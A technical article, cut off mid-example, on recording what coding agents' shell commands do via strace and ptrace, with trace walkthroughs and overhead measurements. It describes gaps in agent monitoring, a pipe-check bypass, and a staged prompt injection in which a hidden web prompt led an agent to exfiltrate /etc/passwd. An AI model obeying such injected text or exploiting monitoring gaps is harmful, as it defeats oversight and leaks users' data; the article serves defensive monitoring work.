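# Logging the Effects of Coding Agents' Shell Commands with strace and ptrace

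## What an agent's shell command does and what strace records

strace is a Linux program that runs another program and writes down the requests it makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls files, network connections and the starting of programs. A program that wants to open a file or contact a server has to ask the kernel for it, and each such request is a system call. The manual page, *strace(1)*, describes the output: the name of every system call, its arguments and its return value, plus any signals the program receives (short notifications, such as the one Ctrl-C sends). System administrators and programmers mostly use strace to find out why a program misbehaves.

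A coding agent combines a language model with software that lets the model read files, edit them and run shell commands. Much of what an agent does to a computer happens through those commands, and it is often unclear from a command's text what it will change. One can use the system calls that strace records to build a per-command effect log, a record of what one agent command changed or tried to change.

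Paul Kranenburg wrote strace in 1991 for SunOS, Sun's version of Unix, and took the idea from Sun's `trace` utility. In his 1991 *README*, he recommended it for debugging programs whose source code was unavailable, which "unfortunately includes almost all of the Sun supplied system software". Branko Lankester ported it to Linux and wrote the kernel support. Dmitry Levin has maintained it since 2009.

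### How an agent's command runs

A language model only produces text, so the program around it, called the harness, runs the commands. Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation describes the steps for its Claude models. The model outputs a structured request containing a command, such as `ls *.py`. The harness passes that string to bash, a shell (a program that interprets command lines), and sends the command's output back to the model. The model then outputs another request or a prose answer.

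The shell replaces `*.py` with the matching file names, opens the files in redirections such as `> test.txt`, and starts the programs that the command names. Each program runs as a new process, which has its own memory and an identifying number called the process ID. To start one, the shell typically copies itself (a fork), and the copy then replaces its program with the requested one (an exec). The new program may start others. The process started for a command and all its descendants form the command's process tree. Lecture slides from UT Austin show the top of such a tree for OpenAI's Codex agent, with six shells under one `codex` process. Each shell runs a single command, such as `uv run pytest`, and returns its own output and exit status.

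Harnesses differ in how long they keep a shell running. Anthropic's tool keeps one bash process alive across commands, so a `cd` in one command still applies in the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs each command in a separate process, according to the company's *Tools reference*. The small open-source agent mini-swe-agent does the same, and much of its stability comes from this independence, according to its page on PyPI, the Python package index. A fresh process per command is convenient for tracing because the log can start with that process. A long-lived shell puts many commands under one parent process, and Anthropic's sample code has to print a unique marker line after each command to find where its output ends.

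A command can also keep changing files after the model has received a result for it. When a command outlasts its timeout (two minutes by default), Claude Code usually moves it to the background and lets the model continue.

### Why the command text and its output are a poor record

In one of Anthropic's examples, the model installs a library with `pip install requests`, writes a short script, and runs it with `python fetch_joke.py`. The last command contacts a web server, but a reader has to go back to the command that created the script to find the address. Similarly, `pip install requests` names the package but not the files that the installation will create.

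Small differences in how a command is spelled can also change its effects. `sed` is a standard program for editing text by rule, and its `-i` option changes a file in place. *Command-Line Options*, a chapter of the GNU sed manual, warns that `sed -Ei` edits a file without keeping a backup, while `sed -iE` saves a backup with E added to its name. Running `sed -ni` without an explicit print instruction empties the file.

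Software that parses the command text has similar trouble. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample check that is meant to reject pipes, the `|` operator that feeds one program's output to another. The check accepts `cat data.txt|grep x` because the parser treats `data.txt|grep` as one word. Anthropic acknowledges this and calls the check a tripwire for obvious mistakes rather than an enforcement boundary.

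A command's printed output is also an incomplete record of what it did. Anthropic's sample audit log keeps the command and the first 200 characters of its output, while Claude Code gives the model roughly 30,000 characters of a successful command's output directly. The larger problem is that programs print what their developers thought a user would want to read. A successful `sed -i`, which edits a file in place, normally prints nothing.

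Anthropic's software kit for building agents can save copies of files before the agent changes them, so that a user can restore an earlier state. According to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, the feature covers only changes made through the dedicated editing tools. It does not undo what `sed -i` or another shell command did to a file, unless one of those tools had already modified the same file in the main conversation.

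### Reading a line of strace output

strace works through ptrace, a Linux interface by which one process observes and controls another. The observing process, here strace, is the tracer. The observed thread is the tracee; a process has one or more threads, each carrying out its own sequence of instructions. The kernel halts the tracee around its system calls so that strace can read the arguments and the result, which slows the command down.

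The manual page gives this line from tracing `cat /dev/null`:

```
open("/dev/null", O_RDONLY) = 3
```

The name of the system call comes first, then its arguments in parentheses, then the value the kernel returned. `O_RDONLY` is the flag for read-only access. The 3 is a file descriptor, a number that the kernel assigns to an open file or network connection and that the process then uses to refer to it. By convention, 0, 1 and 2 are standard input, standard output and standard error, so the first file a program opens usually gets 3.

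File descriptors make traces harder to read because a line such as `write(4, ...` shows a number instead of a path. To identify the file, the reader has to find the call that returned 4 and check that the process did not close that descriptor and reuse the number before the write. The `-y` option saves this work by printing the path next to the descriptor.

When a call fails, the return value is typically -1, followed by an error code and its meaning:

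```
open("/foo/bar", O_RDONLY) = -1 ENOENT (No such file or directory)
```

An effect log should keep failed calls that would have changed something. If a command tries to delete a file and the kernel returns a permission error, the disk is unchanged, but a reviewer may still want to know about the attempt.

The arguments show what kind of access a program asked for. Here is the manual page's example of a shell carrying out the redirection `>>xyzzy`:

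```
open("xyzzy", O_WRONLY|O_APPEND|O_CREAT, 0666) = 3
```

The flags specify that the file should be opened for writing, with new data added at the end, and created if it does not exist. 0666 gives the permissions requested for a new file. The path is relative, so the file it refers to depends on the process's working directory at the time of the call. Current programs mostly use a newer call, `openat`, which has an extra first argument specifying the directory that a relative path starts from. The value `AT_FDCWD` means the current working directory.

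Two features of strace's output can mislead newcomers. With the `-f` option, strace also traces child processes, and lines from different processes interleave. If one process makes a system call before another's has returned, strace splits the earlier call across two lines, marked "unfinished" and "resumed". By default, strace also cuts strings after 32 bytes, except file names, which it prints in full. A default trace therefore identifies the file a program wrote to but often shows only the beginning of what it wrote.

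### A constructed example: `sed -i`

Suppose a file called `app.conf` contains the single line `debug = true`, and an agent runs:

```
sed -i 's/true/false/' app.conf
```

The following trace is constructed for illustration. It omits the lines from program start-up and some housekeeping calls.

```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "app.conf", O_RDONLY) = 3
openat(AT_FDCWD, "./sedk3VbQa", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0600) = 4
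read(3, "debug = true\n", 4096) = 13
write(4, "debug = false\n", 14) = 14
read(3, "", 4096) = 0
close(3) = 0
close(4) = 0
rename("./sedk3VbQa", "app.conf") = 0
```

sed opens `app.conf` for reading only. It then creates a new file with a random name, and the flag `O_EXCL` makes that call fail if a file of the same name already exists. It reads 13 bytes from the old file and writes 14 to the new one; "false" is a letter longer than "true". The empty `read` marks the end of the input. Finally sed renames the new file to `app.conf`, and the old file loses its name. The option promises an edit in place, yet the process never writes to the original file.

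A real trace follows the same pattern. In *econf*, a thread on a Gentoo Linux developers' mailing list, Warner (2013) wanted to show that sed replaces a file in a single step. He spent about two minutes looking for the rename in sed's source code, then ran strace instead. The output shows sed opening the original for reading, creating a temporary file, and renaming it over the original.

The distinction matters when a Linux file has several names, called hard links, because after `sed -i` the other names still lead to the old content. In *Man page description is wrong for -i*, Gordon (2018) closed a bug report about this as intended behaviour and noted that the in-place modes of Perl and Ruby work the same way. If `app.conf` is a symbolic link, a small file that points to another path, sed by default replaces the link and leaves the file it pointed to unchanged. sed can also change a file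 marked read-only. A reply in a bug report at GNU (2021) explains that sed never writes to the original, so that file's permissions do not apply.

An effect log that looks only for files opened for writing would report `sedk3VbQa`, which no longer exists under that name, and would miss `app.conf`. The log has to treat the destination of a successful rename as a changed file. It should also connect the earlier `write` to that destination so the reader can see where the new content came from.

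### Tool-call logs, system-call traces and the disk

A single command can have three different records, and people often use one as if it were another. For the constructed example, the records would contain the following.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's log of tool calls | The command text, the empty output, the exit status, and usually the conversation that led to the command | The temporary file and the rename |
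| The system-call trace | Each call in order, with its result, including calls that failed | The reason for the command, and the rest of any long string |
| The disk afterwards | `app.conf` with its new line | Which process made the change, and the steps in between |

The disk shows what a file contains now, but finding out what changed requires an earlier copy for comparison. The comparison misses files that the command created and then deleted, and data that it sent over the network, both of which a trace can record. However, it does show changes made by processes outside the traced tree, which the trace misses.

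Some products described as strace for AI agents, such as agent-strace, do not record system calls. According to its PyPI page, *agent-trace*, agent-strace captures sessions in one of three ways: the harness can call it before and after each tool call, it can sit between the agent and an external tool server and copy the messages, or a programmer can wrap individual Python functions with it. None of these methods observes the processes that a shell command starts. In the page's sample session, the entry for a test run shows only the command `python -m pytest tests/ -v 2>&1` and that it failed with exit code 1.

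Khare, the project's author, calls this the "system layer" in *Tracing what agents do, not what they say*, in contrast to logs of the model's own activity. That is a loose use of the term. For instance, agent-strace can check a session against network rules, but only by looking for web addresses in the text of shell commands. It misses `pip install requests`, which normally contacts a package server but contains no address. The tool is still useful for reconstructing a session because it keeps the prompts and the model's responses, which strace run on a single shell command doesn't capture.

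### The case for recording at the kernel, and the missing purpose

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues for monitoring agents below the harness, at the kernel interface. Monitoring code inside an agent framework needs constant updates as the framework changes, and it is easy to get around: "a single shell command escapes their view". The kernel interface changes far more slowly, and a program cannot open a file or start another program without it. The AgentSight system records through eBPF, which runs small checked programs inside the kernel, rather than through ptrace, but the argument also applies to strace.

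Zheng and colleagues' claim that monitoring at the kernel leaves no system action unobserved holds only for the calls that a tool records. They give `openat2`, `connect` and `execve` as examples of the calls that AgentSight watches. A recorder limited to those three would miss the rename that replaces `app.conf`.

A bare system-call trace doesn't show an agent's purpose, so an agent that writes a data-analysis script looks the same as a compromised agent that writes a malicious one. To recover the purpose, AgentSight also intercepts the traffic between the agent and its model, then matches it to the system calls by process ancestry, timing (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds), and file names or commands that appear in both.

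In one test of AgentSight, an agent building a C project followed the project's instructions to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second language model judged that the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal. This was a single staged attack, and the paper does not report how often the method raises false alarms on ordinary work. Reading `/etc/passwd` is routine, and one example in the strace manual page shows a plain `ls -l` doing it. Sending the file to an outside server is more suspicious, but a backup job might do that too, so a reviewer needs the agent's instructions to distinguish an attack from a backup.

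A harness that starts strace itself can avoid part of this matching problem. It has a record of which tool call led to each command, so it can store the trace under that call's identifier instead of inferring the connection from timing. A person or another model still has to judge whether the effects shown in the system calls match the purpose stated in the conversation.

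## How ptrace stops a program at each system call, and what a stop costs

According to the BUGS section of the strace manual, "A traced process runs slowly." This is because ptrace makes the kernel halt the calling thread twice for every system call, wake strace each time, and keep the thread halted until strace restarts it. This typically adds some tens of microseconds (millionths of a second) to each call. The delay is too short to notice on one call, but it adds up when a program makes millions of them.

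### Attaching to the command

strace has to become the command's tracer before the command does anything worth recording. The simplest way starts with a fork. The new process makes the request `PTRACE_TRACEME`, which turns its parent into its tracer, and then execs the command. As the Linux manual's *ptrace(2)* page explains, this request does not halt the process. The new process therefore commonly sends itself a stop signal before the exec, so that the tracer has time to set its options.

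A tracer can also attach to a running process with `PTRACE_SEIZE`, available since Linux 3.4, which sets the options in the same step and does not stop the process. The older `PTRACE_ATTACH` sends the process a stop signal, which the tracer then has to catch and discard. If another process sends a stop signal at the same moment, that signal can get lost.

A tracer attaches to each thread individually, so a process with eight threads is eight tracees, and each one stops and restarts separately. The kernel can automatically attach the tracer to new threads and child processes, which is how strace follows a command that starts other programs.

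### The tracing loop

After attaching, strace repeats a few steps until the command ends. This is a simplified version:

```
restart the first tracee with PTRACE_SYSCALL
loop:
    thread, status = waitpid(any tracee)      # sleep until a tracee stops
    if the thread has exited:
        forget it; leave the loop if no tracees remain
        continue
    signal = 0
    if status indicates a system-call stop:
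        info = PTRACE_GET_SYSCALL_INFO(thread)
        if info.op is ENTRY:                  # syscall-enter-stop
            copy paths and other strings with process_vm_readv
            print the call's name and arguments
        if info.op is EXIT:                   # syscall-exit-stop
            print the return value
    else if status indicates a signal:
        signal = that signal                  # pass it on to the tracee
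    restart the thread with PTRACE_SYSCALL, delivering signal
```

Before `sed -i` opens `app.conf`, strace restarts sed with `PTRACE_SYSCALL`, which lets the thread run normally until it next enters or leaves a system call. strace then blocks in `waitpid`, which a parent process normally uses to find out that a child has ended. ptrace uses the same call to report stops.

When sed calls `openat`, the kernel halts the thread before carrying out the call, in what is known as a syscall-enter-stop. `waitpid` then returns the thread's ID and a status code to strace. By default, a system-call stop has the same code as SIGTRAP, the signal that debuggers use for breakpoints. The option `PTRACE_O_TRACESYSGOOD` adds a bit that distinguishes the two. Without it, a tracer would need an extra request at every stop to distinguish them. According to the Linux manual, this "may be somewhat expensive" because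 these stops happen twice per call.

strace then needs the arguments. A program passes the number of the system call and up to six arguments in the processor's registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. *Intercepting and Emulating Linux System Calls with Ptrace* (2018) builds a minimal strace in C that copies these registers and prints them as plain numbers. That output is hard to use, because for `openat` the second argument is only the memory address at which the path begins. A complete tracer has to know which arguments are addresses and fetch the text from the tracee's memory. The system call `process_vm_readv` does this, copying whole blocks from one process to another.

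Since Linux 5.3, `PTRACE_GET_SYSCALL_INFO` has returned the call's number and arguments in one structure, with a field that marks the stop as an entry or an exit. Older requests lacked this field, so the tracer had to record whether each thread's last stop was an entry or an exit, and one mistake could make it treat arguments as results.

Next, strace restarts sed with another `PTRACE_SYSCALL`. The kernel opens the file and halts the thread again, in the syscall-exit-stop, where strace reads the return value. If strace had used `PTRACE_CONT` instead, the thread would not have stopped again, and the trace would not show whether the call had succeeded. An effect log needs this second stop to distinguish a deleted file from a refused deletion. The kernel also fills in some arguments during the call, such as the text in `read(3, "debug = true\n", 4096) = 13`, so strace has to wait for the second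 stop to read them.

A thread can spend a long time between its two stops, for instance while it waits for a server to respond. ptrace treats a thread blocked inside a call as running, so strace can handle other threads in the meantime. This is why traces contain "unfinished" and "resumed" lines.

### Counting the switches

ptrace is a single system call that takes the name of an operation as an argument, so each request strace makes is itself a system call. To record one `openat`, the loop above calls `waitpid`, `PTRACE_GET_SYSCALL_INFO` and `PTRACE_SYSCALL` at both stops, plus `process_vm_readv` for the path and `write` for the line of output. That comes to eight system calls by strace for one by sed.

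Changing from one process to another usually costs more than these calls do. The sequence for one traced call contains four such changes, known as context switches:

| Step | What happens | Context switch |
|---|---|---|
| Syscall-enter-stop | The kernel halts the tracee before the call runs and wakes strace | Tracee to strace |
| Restart | strace reads the arguments and restarts the tracee | strace to tracee |
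| Syscall-exit-stop | The kernel carries out the call, halts the tracee and wakes strace | Tracee to strace |
| Restart | strace reads the result and restarts the tracee | strace to tracee |

Chaignon (2020), in *strace –seccomp-bpf*, also counts two context switches at each stop. Without tracing, a system call that does not have to wait needs none, because the kernel does the work and returns to the same thread.

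Some descriptions instead count movements into and out of the kernel. An untraced call has two, and a traced call has at least six: one from the tracee into the kernel, two at each of the two stops (out to strace and back), and one back out to the tracee. The tutorial *Ptrace and You* counts eight, four for each stop (tracee to kernel, kernel to tracer, tracer to kernel, kernel to tracee). This is slightly too many because the tracee stays inside the kernel between its two stops.

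### Why `-e trace=` hides lines but keeps the stops

strace has an option for choosing which calls to print. With `strace -e trace=openat`, the output contains only `openat` lines. One might expect this to make tracing cheap when the chosen calls are rare, but the kernel still halts the program at every call.

`PTRACE_SYSCALL` has no argument for naming a system call, so the tracee stops at the next entry to or exit from any call. strace gets the call's number only after the kernel has halted the tracee and switched to strace. If the user did not ask for that call, strace prints nothing and restarts the thread, which stops again when the call exits.

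Gregg (2014) demonstrated this in *strace Wow Much Syscall* with `dd`, which copies data in blocks of a chosen size. He copied 512,000 bytes in one-byte blocks from `/dev/zero`, a source of endless zeros, to `/dev/null`, which discards its input. The copy took 0.103851 seconds. He then repeated it under strace, set to print only `accept` calls, a network call that `dd` never makes. strace printed nothing, but the copy took 45.9599 seconds, about 442 times as long.

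The option does save strace some work at each stop, since it need not fetch strings or write a line. Selecting only calls such as `rename` and `connect` makes an effect log much shorter, but the command still stops twice at every `read`. Avoiding the unwanted stops requires a seccomp filter, a small program that runs in the kernel and selects the calls at which to stop.

### A model of the cost

A simple formula describes the effect on a program that does one thing at a time:

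traced time = untraced time + N × c

N is the number of system calls the program makes, including those strace does not print. The added time per call, c, includes both stops, the four context switches and strace's own processing. If a command takes 10 seconds, makes 200,000 calls, and c is 15 microseconds, tracing adds 3 seconds.

Dividing both sides by the untraced time gives the slowdown factor:

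slowdown factor = 1 + (calls per second without tracing) × c

A command's slowdown factor therefore depends on how often it makes system calls, not on how long it runs. With c at 15 microseconds, a program that makes 1,000 calls per second takes 1.5% longer. At 100,000 calls per second, it takes two and a half times as long. *Software Performance Analysis* puts the overhead at several microseconds per call. Its example of light use is the compression program gzip, which spends most of its time computing and makes relatively few calls. Gregg's `dd` test, which he presents as a worst case, does almost no computation between calls.

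The formula uses one value of c for every call, so c is an average over the calls a program makes. The average is needed because strace does more work for a call with a long structure to decode than for `getpid`, which takes no arguments and returns the process ID.

### Working out c from published tests

Several people have timed programs that do little except make system calls, with and without tracing. Subtracting the untraced time from the traced time and dividing by the number of calls gives c. Their values for c range from about 1 to 45 microseconds on ordinary computers, partly because the clocks measured different things.

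For each byte, `dd` makes one `read` and one `write`, so Gregg's copy made about 1,024,000 calls. Dividing the difference of 45.86 seconds by that number gives a c of 44.8 microseconds. The times are the elapsed copying times that `dd` reported, so they exclude the start-up of `dd` and strace.

The maintainers of strace later ran the same commands on an Intel i7-3960X processor. In *strace*, a conference talk about the program's performance, Syromiatnikov and Levin (2020) report 0.128 seconds untraced and 17.5 seconds traced. These times give a c of 17.0 microseconds, less than half of Gregg's figure.

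A multithreaded test from 2023 suggests an even smaller added time per call. It started four threads that each called `stat`, which requests information about a file, one million times. It measured elapsed time from before the first thread started until the last one ended. Three untraced runs averaged 0.98 seconds and three traced runs averaged 49.4 seconds, so tracing added 12.1 microseconds per call. strace only counted calls in this test, so c includes no time for printing. strace's summary listed 21 microseconds per call and a total of nearly 88 seconds, which is longer than the whole test because it adds together the times of four threads that ran simultaneously. The 21-microsecond figure therefore cannot serve as c.

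*SysComb* (2026) compares ways of intercepting system calls on a newer kernel, Linux 6.8, running on an AMD Threadripper 2950X. It timed one million consecutive `getpid` calls. A call averaged 166 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) without interception and 11,931 with ptrace, so c was 11.8 microseconds.

The timings in *Ptrace and You* are the outlier, giving a c of only 1.2 microseconds. Its test program called `getpid` ten million times, which took 0.82 seconds untraced and 13.18 seconds traced. The tutorial calls this a 15-fold slowdown, though the times differ by a factor of 16.

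The choice of clock may explain much of this low result. *Ptrace and You* describes the 0.82 seconds as user time, which counts only the processor time a program spends outside the kernel, but doesn't specify which clock it used for the traced run. If the traced run's 13.18 seconds is also user time, it omits most of the time that tracing adds. In one of Syromiatnikov and Levin's measurements, about 95% of the processor time that strace used was inside the kernel. A laptop could also have switched faster than the Threadripper, but a tenfold difference seems unlikely. The tutorial describes the test as very rough.

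| Test | Calls | Untraced | Traced | Slowdown factor | c in microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `getpid` loop, *Ptrace and You* | 10,000,000 | 0.82 s | 13.18 s | 16 | 1.2 |
| `getpid` loop, *SysComb* | 1,000,000 | 166 ns per call | 11,931 ns per call | 72 | 11.8 |
| `stat` in four threads, 2023 | 4,000,019 | 0.98 s | 49.4 s | 50 | 12.1 |
| `dd`, Syromiatnikov and Levin | 1,024,000 | 0.128 s | 17.5 s | 137 | 17.0 |
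| `dd`, Gregg | 1,024,000 | 0.104 s | 46.0 s | 443 | 44.8 |

A reasonable rough estimate for a current x86 machine is 10 to 20 microseconds per call. *The Endokernel* (2021) measured about 20 microseconds per call for a ptrace monitor that it compared with its own system.

These tests all ran with minimal strace output or without strace. A tracer that produces a real effect log has to fetch paths and write lines, so the calls it logs take longer than these figures suggest.

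### Why the cost per call varies so much

Most of c comes from switching between processes. *DMON* (2019) offers a fairly direct test. DMON runs several versions of a program side by side and checks that their system calls agree, originally through ptrace. Its developers then moved the monitor into the same process as the program, which removed the context switches. A `read` went from 15 times its normal duration to 1.51 times, and `getcwd`, which returns the current directory, went from 33 times to 1.58. The monitor was still checking the calls, so the checking could account for only a small part of the earlier slowdown.

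*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about rr, a debugger that uses ptrace to record a program so that a developer can replay it. When rr recorded Firefox running its test suite, context switches from ptrace were the main bottleneck.

During a context switch, the processor has to save one program's registers and load the other's, and it often has to discard its stored translations of memory addresses. The switch can also slow the tracee afterwards, because the two programs share the processor's caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. strace's data may replace the tracee's, which the processor then has to fetch again from slower memory. *Measuring Software Performance on Linux* (2018) found that a switch took at least 3,400 processor cycles on its test system, and often around 30,000. At 3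 gigahertz, four switches would then take between 4.5 and 40 microseconds, which is close to the range of the elapsed-time results above. A switch takes even longer if the process moves to another processor core at the same time.

Recorders that run inside the kernel add little overhead because they don't need to switch to a separate monitor. *SysComb*'s own recorder added 0.13 microseconds to a `getpid` call. In *Benchmarking Performance Overhead of DTrace on FreeBSD and eBPF on Linux*, Piotrowski measured an overhead of less than 0.08 microseconds for a basic kernel probe on a `dd` loop.

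Hardware matters as well. Syromiatnikov and Levin ran the `dd` test on five machines with different types of processor, and c differed tenfold between the best and the worst:

| Processor | Untraced | Traced | Slowdown factor | c in microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System z12 | 0.22 s | 6.59 s | 30 | 6.2 |
| Intel i7-3960X | 0.13 s | 17.5 s | 137 | 17.0 |
| Intel i7-3960X with security mitigations | 0.54 s | 20.2 s | 37 | 19.2 |
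| IBM POWER9 | 0.48 s | 18.1 s | 38 | 17.2 |
| Broadcom BCM2835 (ARM) | 0.73 s | 42.3 s | 58 | 40.6 |
| Cavium Octeon (MIPS) | 1.75 s | 66.7 s | 38 | 63.4 |

The two Intel rows come from the same processor, but the second was measured with kernel and processor updates that protect against attacks that extract secret data through side effects of how processors work. These updates add work whenever a program enters or leaves the kernel. They raised c by 13%, but the slowdown factor fell from 137 to 37 because the untraced copy became about four times slower.

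The slowdown factor of a small benchmark can therefore mislead in both directions. The POWER9 and the Octeon have the same factor, although tracing a call takes almost four times as long on the Octeon. The number of calls and c are more useful than a headline such as "442 times slower" for predicting how long an agent's command will take.

The tracer's work makes up the rest of c. For every extra request it makes at a stop, the tracer has to enter the kernel again, and the tracee waits until all the requests have finished. Printing can also lengthen the wait. In the call sequences that Syromiatnikov and Levin show, strace writes its line before it restarts the tracee, so the tracee has to wait for the write.

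### How strace's developers lowered the cost

Switching processes at a ptrace stop always takes time, so strace's developers have mostly reduced the number of ptrace requests per stop. Syromiatnikov and Levin describe the main changes.

One of these changes came in 2012, when strace began using `process_vm_readv`, a system call introduced in Linux 3.2. Until then, strace read the tracee's memory with `PTRACE_PEEKDATA`, which returns one word at a time (8 bytes on a 64-bit machine). strace had to make more than twenty system calls to print the result of a single `fstat` call, which returns a structure describing a file. `process_vm_readv` copies the whole structure at once. This change reduced the time to run `ls -l /usr/lib` under strace from 0.372 seconds to 0.262. `ls -l` requests information about every file in a directory, so it benefits more than most commands would. Since 2019, strace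 has also been able to copy an entire page of the tracee's memory and keep it, which saves another system call if the next item it needs is on that page.

The way strace reads registers changed similarly. On x86 machines, it once made six requests to collect the call's number, its arguments and some related values. In 2013 it switched to `PTRACE_GETREGSET`, which returns all the registers in one request. The developer said the purpose was to detect 32-bit programs reliably; the speed was a side benefit.

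Since a change in 2017, strace no longer reads the registers at the exit stop for calls that the user has chosen not to print. Before that, it read them at both stops and discarded the results. Skipping the exit read removes up to a quarter of strace's ptrace requests when a selection is active, but the program still stops twice per call. Gregg's test predates the change, which may explain a little of the gap between his result and the maintainers', although his hardware probably matters more.

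Making strace's own code faster saves little time, as one optimisation shows. At each stop, strace has to look up its record of the thread that stopped. In 2016, Levin added a small cache for these lookups. In his test, which printed nothing, the processor time strace spent outside the kernel fell from 5.51 seconds to 1.29, but the elapsed time fell only from 122 seconds to 115, because strace also used more than 100 seconds of processor time inside the kernel.

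The combined effect on ordinary work is modest. When the maintainers traced a build of strace itself, version 5.4 added about 14% less time than version 4.6.

### One tracer serving many threads

The overhead model assumes that a program does one thing at a time, but builds and test suites often do several. `make -j16` runs up to 16 jobs at once, and each compiler process makes its own system calls. strace handles all of their stops in a single-threaded loop, so traced threads that stop while strace is busy have to wait.

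This limits how many calls per second all the tracees together can make, however many cores the machine has. If strace needs 10 microseconds to handle each call, the limit is 100,000 calls per second. If a parallel build takes 60 seconds untraced and makes 10 million calls, strace needs 100 seconds to handle them, so the traced build takes at least that long, even if more cores would shorten the untraced build.

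In the 2023 `stat` test, four threads made a combined total of about 4 million calls per second untraced, but only 81,000 under strace. The traced threads were almost always halted or waiting for strace, so the program gained little from running four of them.

Valasiadis (2023) raised the problem on the strace developers' mailing list in *strace's performance overhead on multithreaded processes*. Valasiadis works on build-recorder, a ptrace-based tool that records what goes into a software build. On parallel builds, strace used the processor's cores less effectively than an experimental version of build-recorder with a pool of worker threads. The message contains no timings, so it supports the diagnosis but doesn't show how much a redesign of strace would improve performance.

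Giving strace more threads is difficult. *ptrace and NTPL, the missing manpage*, a note by developers of the Go programming language, explains that ptrace requests for a tracee must come from the thread that attached to it. The kernel rejects requests from any other thread in the tracer, as if they came from an unrelated process. Any thread may wait for a stop, but only the one that attached can read the tracee's registers or restart it.

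Splitting the tracees among several tracer threads is also difficult, because when the kernel automatically attaches a new child process, it assigns the child to its parent's tracer. Since a command starts as one process, one tracer thread ends up with its whole process tree. That thread could detach from some tracees to let other threads take them over, but detaching sets a tracee running again, and the log could miss calls made before the new tracer attached. A simpler design keeps all the ptrace requests in one thread and moves other work, such as formatting and writing the log, to worker threads, which shortens the queue but does not remove it.

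For years, strace also served its tracees in an order that could leave some of them waiting. In late 2008, a user reported to Red Hat that some threads of a multithreaded program stopped making progress under `strace -f`. A thread that makes calls in a tight loop is ready for attention again almost as soon as strace restarts it, so a few such threads could keep strace from serving the others. Syromiatnikov and Levin demonstrate this with a program that starts several threads, each calling `getuid` endlessly, and then exits. The program should end almost immediately, but on a POWER9 machine it took 25 seconds with five threads and 101 seconds with six.

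The fix makes strace collect all the waiting threads into a queue before it handles any of them, so each gets a turn. With the fix, the same kind of test took 0.02 seconds for 34 threads and 16.5 seconds for 610. The strace project accepted a fix in early 2009, reverted it later that year after disagreements, and included one in version 5.0, released in March 2019. In the meantime, Red Hat shipped the fix in its own packages. On other systems, anyone tracing parallel builds should check that strace is at least version 5.0.

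Fair turns do not raise the ceiling, because one thread still handles every stop. But the ceiling applies to each strace process separately. If a harness runs several agent commands at once, each under its own strace, a test suite that makes many system calls won't delay the handling of the other commands' stops, provided the machine has spare cores.

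## Following a command through forks, vforks and execs

By default, strace traces only the process it starts, which for an agent's command is usually a shell. The trace of `make -j2` would then show the shell creating a child and waiting for it, but not what make or the compilers did. The `-f` option makes strace trace new processes and threads too. Turning that trace into a per-command effect log takes more work, because lines from many processes are mixed together and some processes may outlive the shell.

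### How the kernel attaches new processes

With the options `PTRACE_O_TRACEFORK`, `PTRACE_O_TRACEVFORK` and `PTRACE_O_TRACECLONE` set, the Linux kernel attaches each new child to its parent's tracer and starts the child in a stopped state. If the tracer instead had to watch for forks and attach to each child itself, a child could delete a file before the tracer attached. The child inherits the options, so the kernel does the same for the child's own children.

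The type of the child's first stop depends on how the tracer attached to the parent. If the tracer used `PTRACE_SEIZE`, the first stop is a `PTRACE_EVENT_STOP`. If it used one of the older methods, the child receives a `SIGSTOP`, which the tracer has to discard. The parent also stops just before its own call returns, and the tracer can then get the new process's ID with `PTRACE_GETEVENTMSG`.

strace itself does not need that request to follow a fork. In the source code of strace 5.16, by Kranenburg, Lankester and colleagues, strace adds a process to its table when an unfamiliar ID reports its first stop. A comment in the code describes a problem with a tiny program that forks and exits at once. The parent occasionally exited before strace had seen the child stop. strace used to quit when its table was empty, so it lost the child. It now quits only when the kernel also reports that there is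 nothing left to wait for.

The parent's stop has a different name depending on how it created the child. fork and vfork each have their own event, but clone can create almost any kind of process or thread, so the kernel looks at its arguments. One of these is the exit signal, which the kernel sends to the parent when the child ends. For an ordinary child process it is SIGCHLD. The Linux manual gives these rules:

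| How the tracee creates the child | Event in the parent | Option that enables it |
|---|---|---|
| vfork, or clone with the flag `CLONE_VFORK` | `PTRACE_EVENT_VFORK` | `PTRACE_O_TRACEVFORK` |
| fork, or clone with SIGCHLD as the exit signal | `PTRACE_EVENT_FORK` | `PTRACE_O_TRACEFORK` |
| Any other clone, including one that creates a thread | `PTRACE_EVENT_CLONE` | `PTRACE_O_TRACECLONE` |

A clone call with the `CLONE_VFORK` flag produces a vfork event, even if it also specifies SIGCHLD. A tracer that set only `PTRACE_O_TRACEFORK` would therefore follow bash's children but miss those that other programs create with vfork. A general-purpose tracer should set `PTRACE_O_TRACEFORK`, `PTRACE_O_TRACEVFORK` and `PTRACE_O_TRACECLONE`. Android's copy of ltrace, a related tool that records calls to library functions, sets all three.

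Following processes adds stops to the two around each system call. When a traced program starts another one, the parent stops at the fork event, and the child stops when it starts, when it execs and when it exits. The parent stops again when it receives SIGCHLD, since a tracee stops for every signal except SIGKILL. If each stop takes half of the 10 to 20 microseconds estimated for a traced call, the five add 25 to 50 microseconds per program. Most programs make so many system calls while starting up that this adds little to the total tracing time.

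### vfork and the suspended parent

After a fork, the child has its own copy of the parent's memory. Linux copies the contents only when one of the processes changes them, but it still has to set up the copy, which takes time for a large process. That work is wasted if the child is about to exec, because exec discards the old memory.

vfork skips the copying. The child runs in the parent's memory, including the parent's stack, where running functions keep their local data. If both ran at once, they would overwrite each other's data, so the kernel suspends the parent until the child execs or exits.

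With tracing, a vfork goes through these steps:

1. The parent calls vfork, and the kernel creates the child and attaches it to the tracer.
2. The parent stops with `PTRACE_EVENT_VFORK`, and the child reports its first stop.
3. The tracer restarts both. The parent remains suspended inside vfork while the child runs.
4. The child execs or exits, which releases the parent.
5. If the tracer has set `PTRACE_O_TRACEVFORKDONE`, the parent stops again with `PTRACE_EVENT_VFORK_DONE`.
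6. vfork returns the child's ID in the parent.

A tracer that handles the parent first and the child second will hang in step 3:

```
waitpid(parent)                        # PTRACE_EVENT_VFORK
child = PTRACE_GETEVENTMSG(parent)
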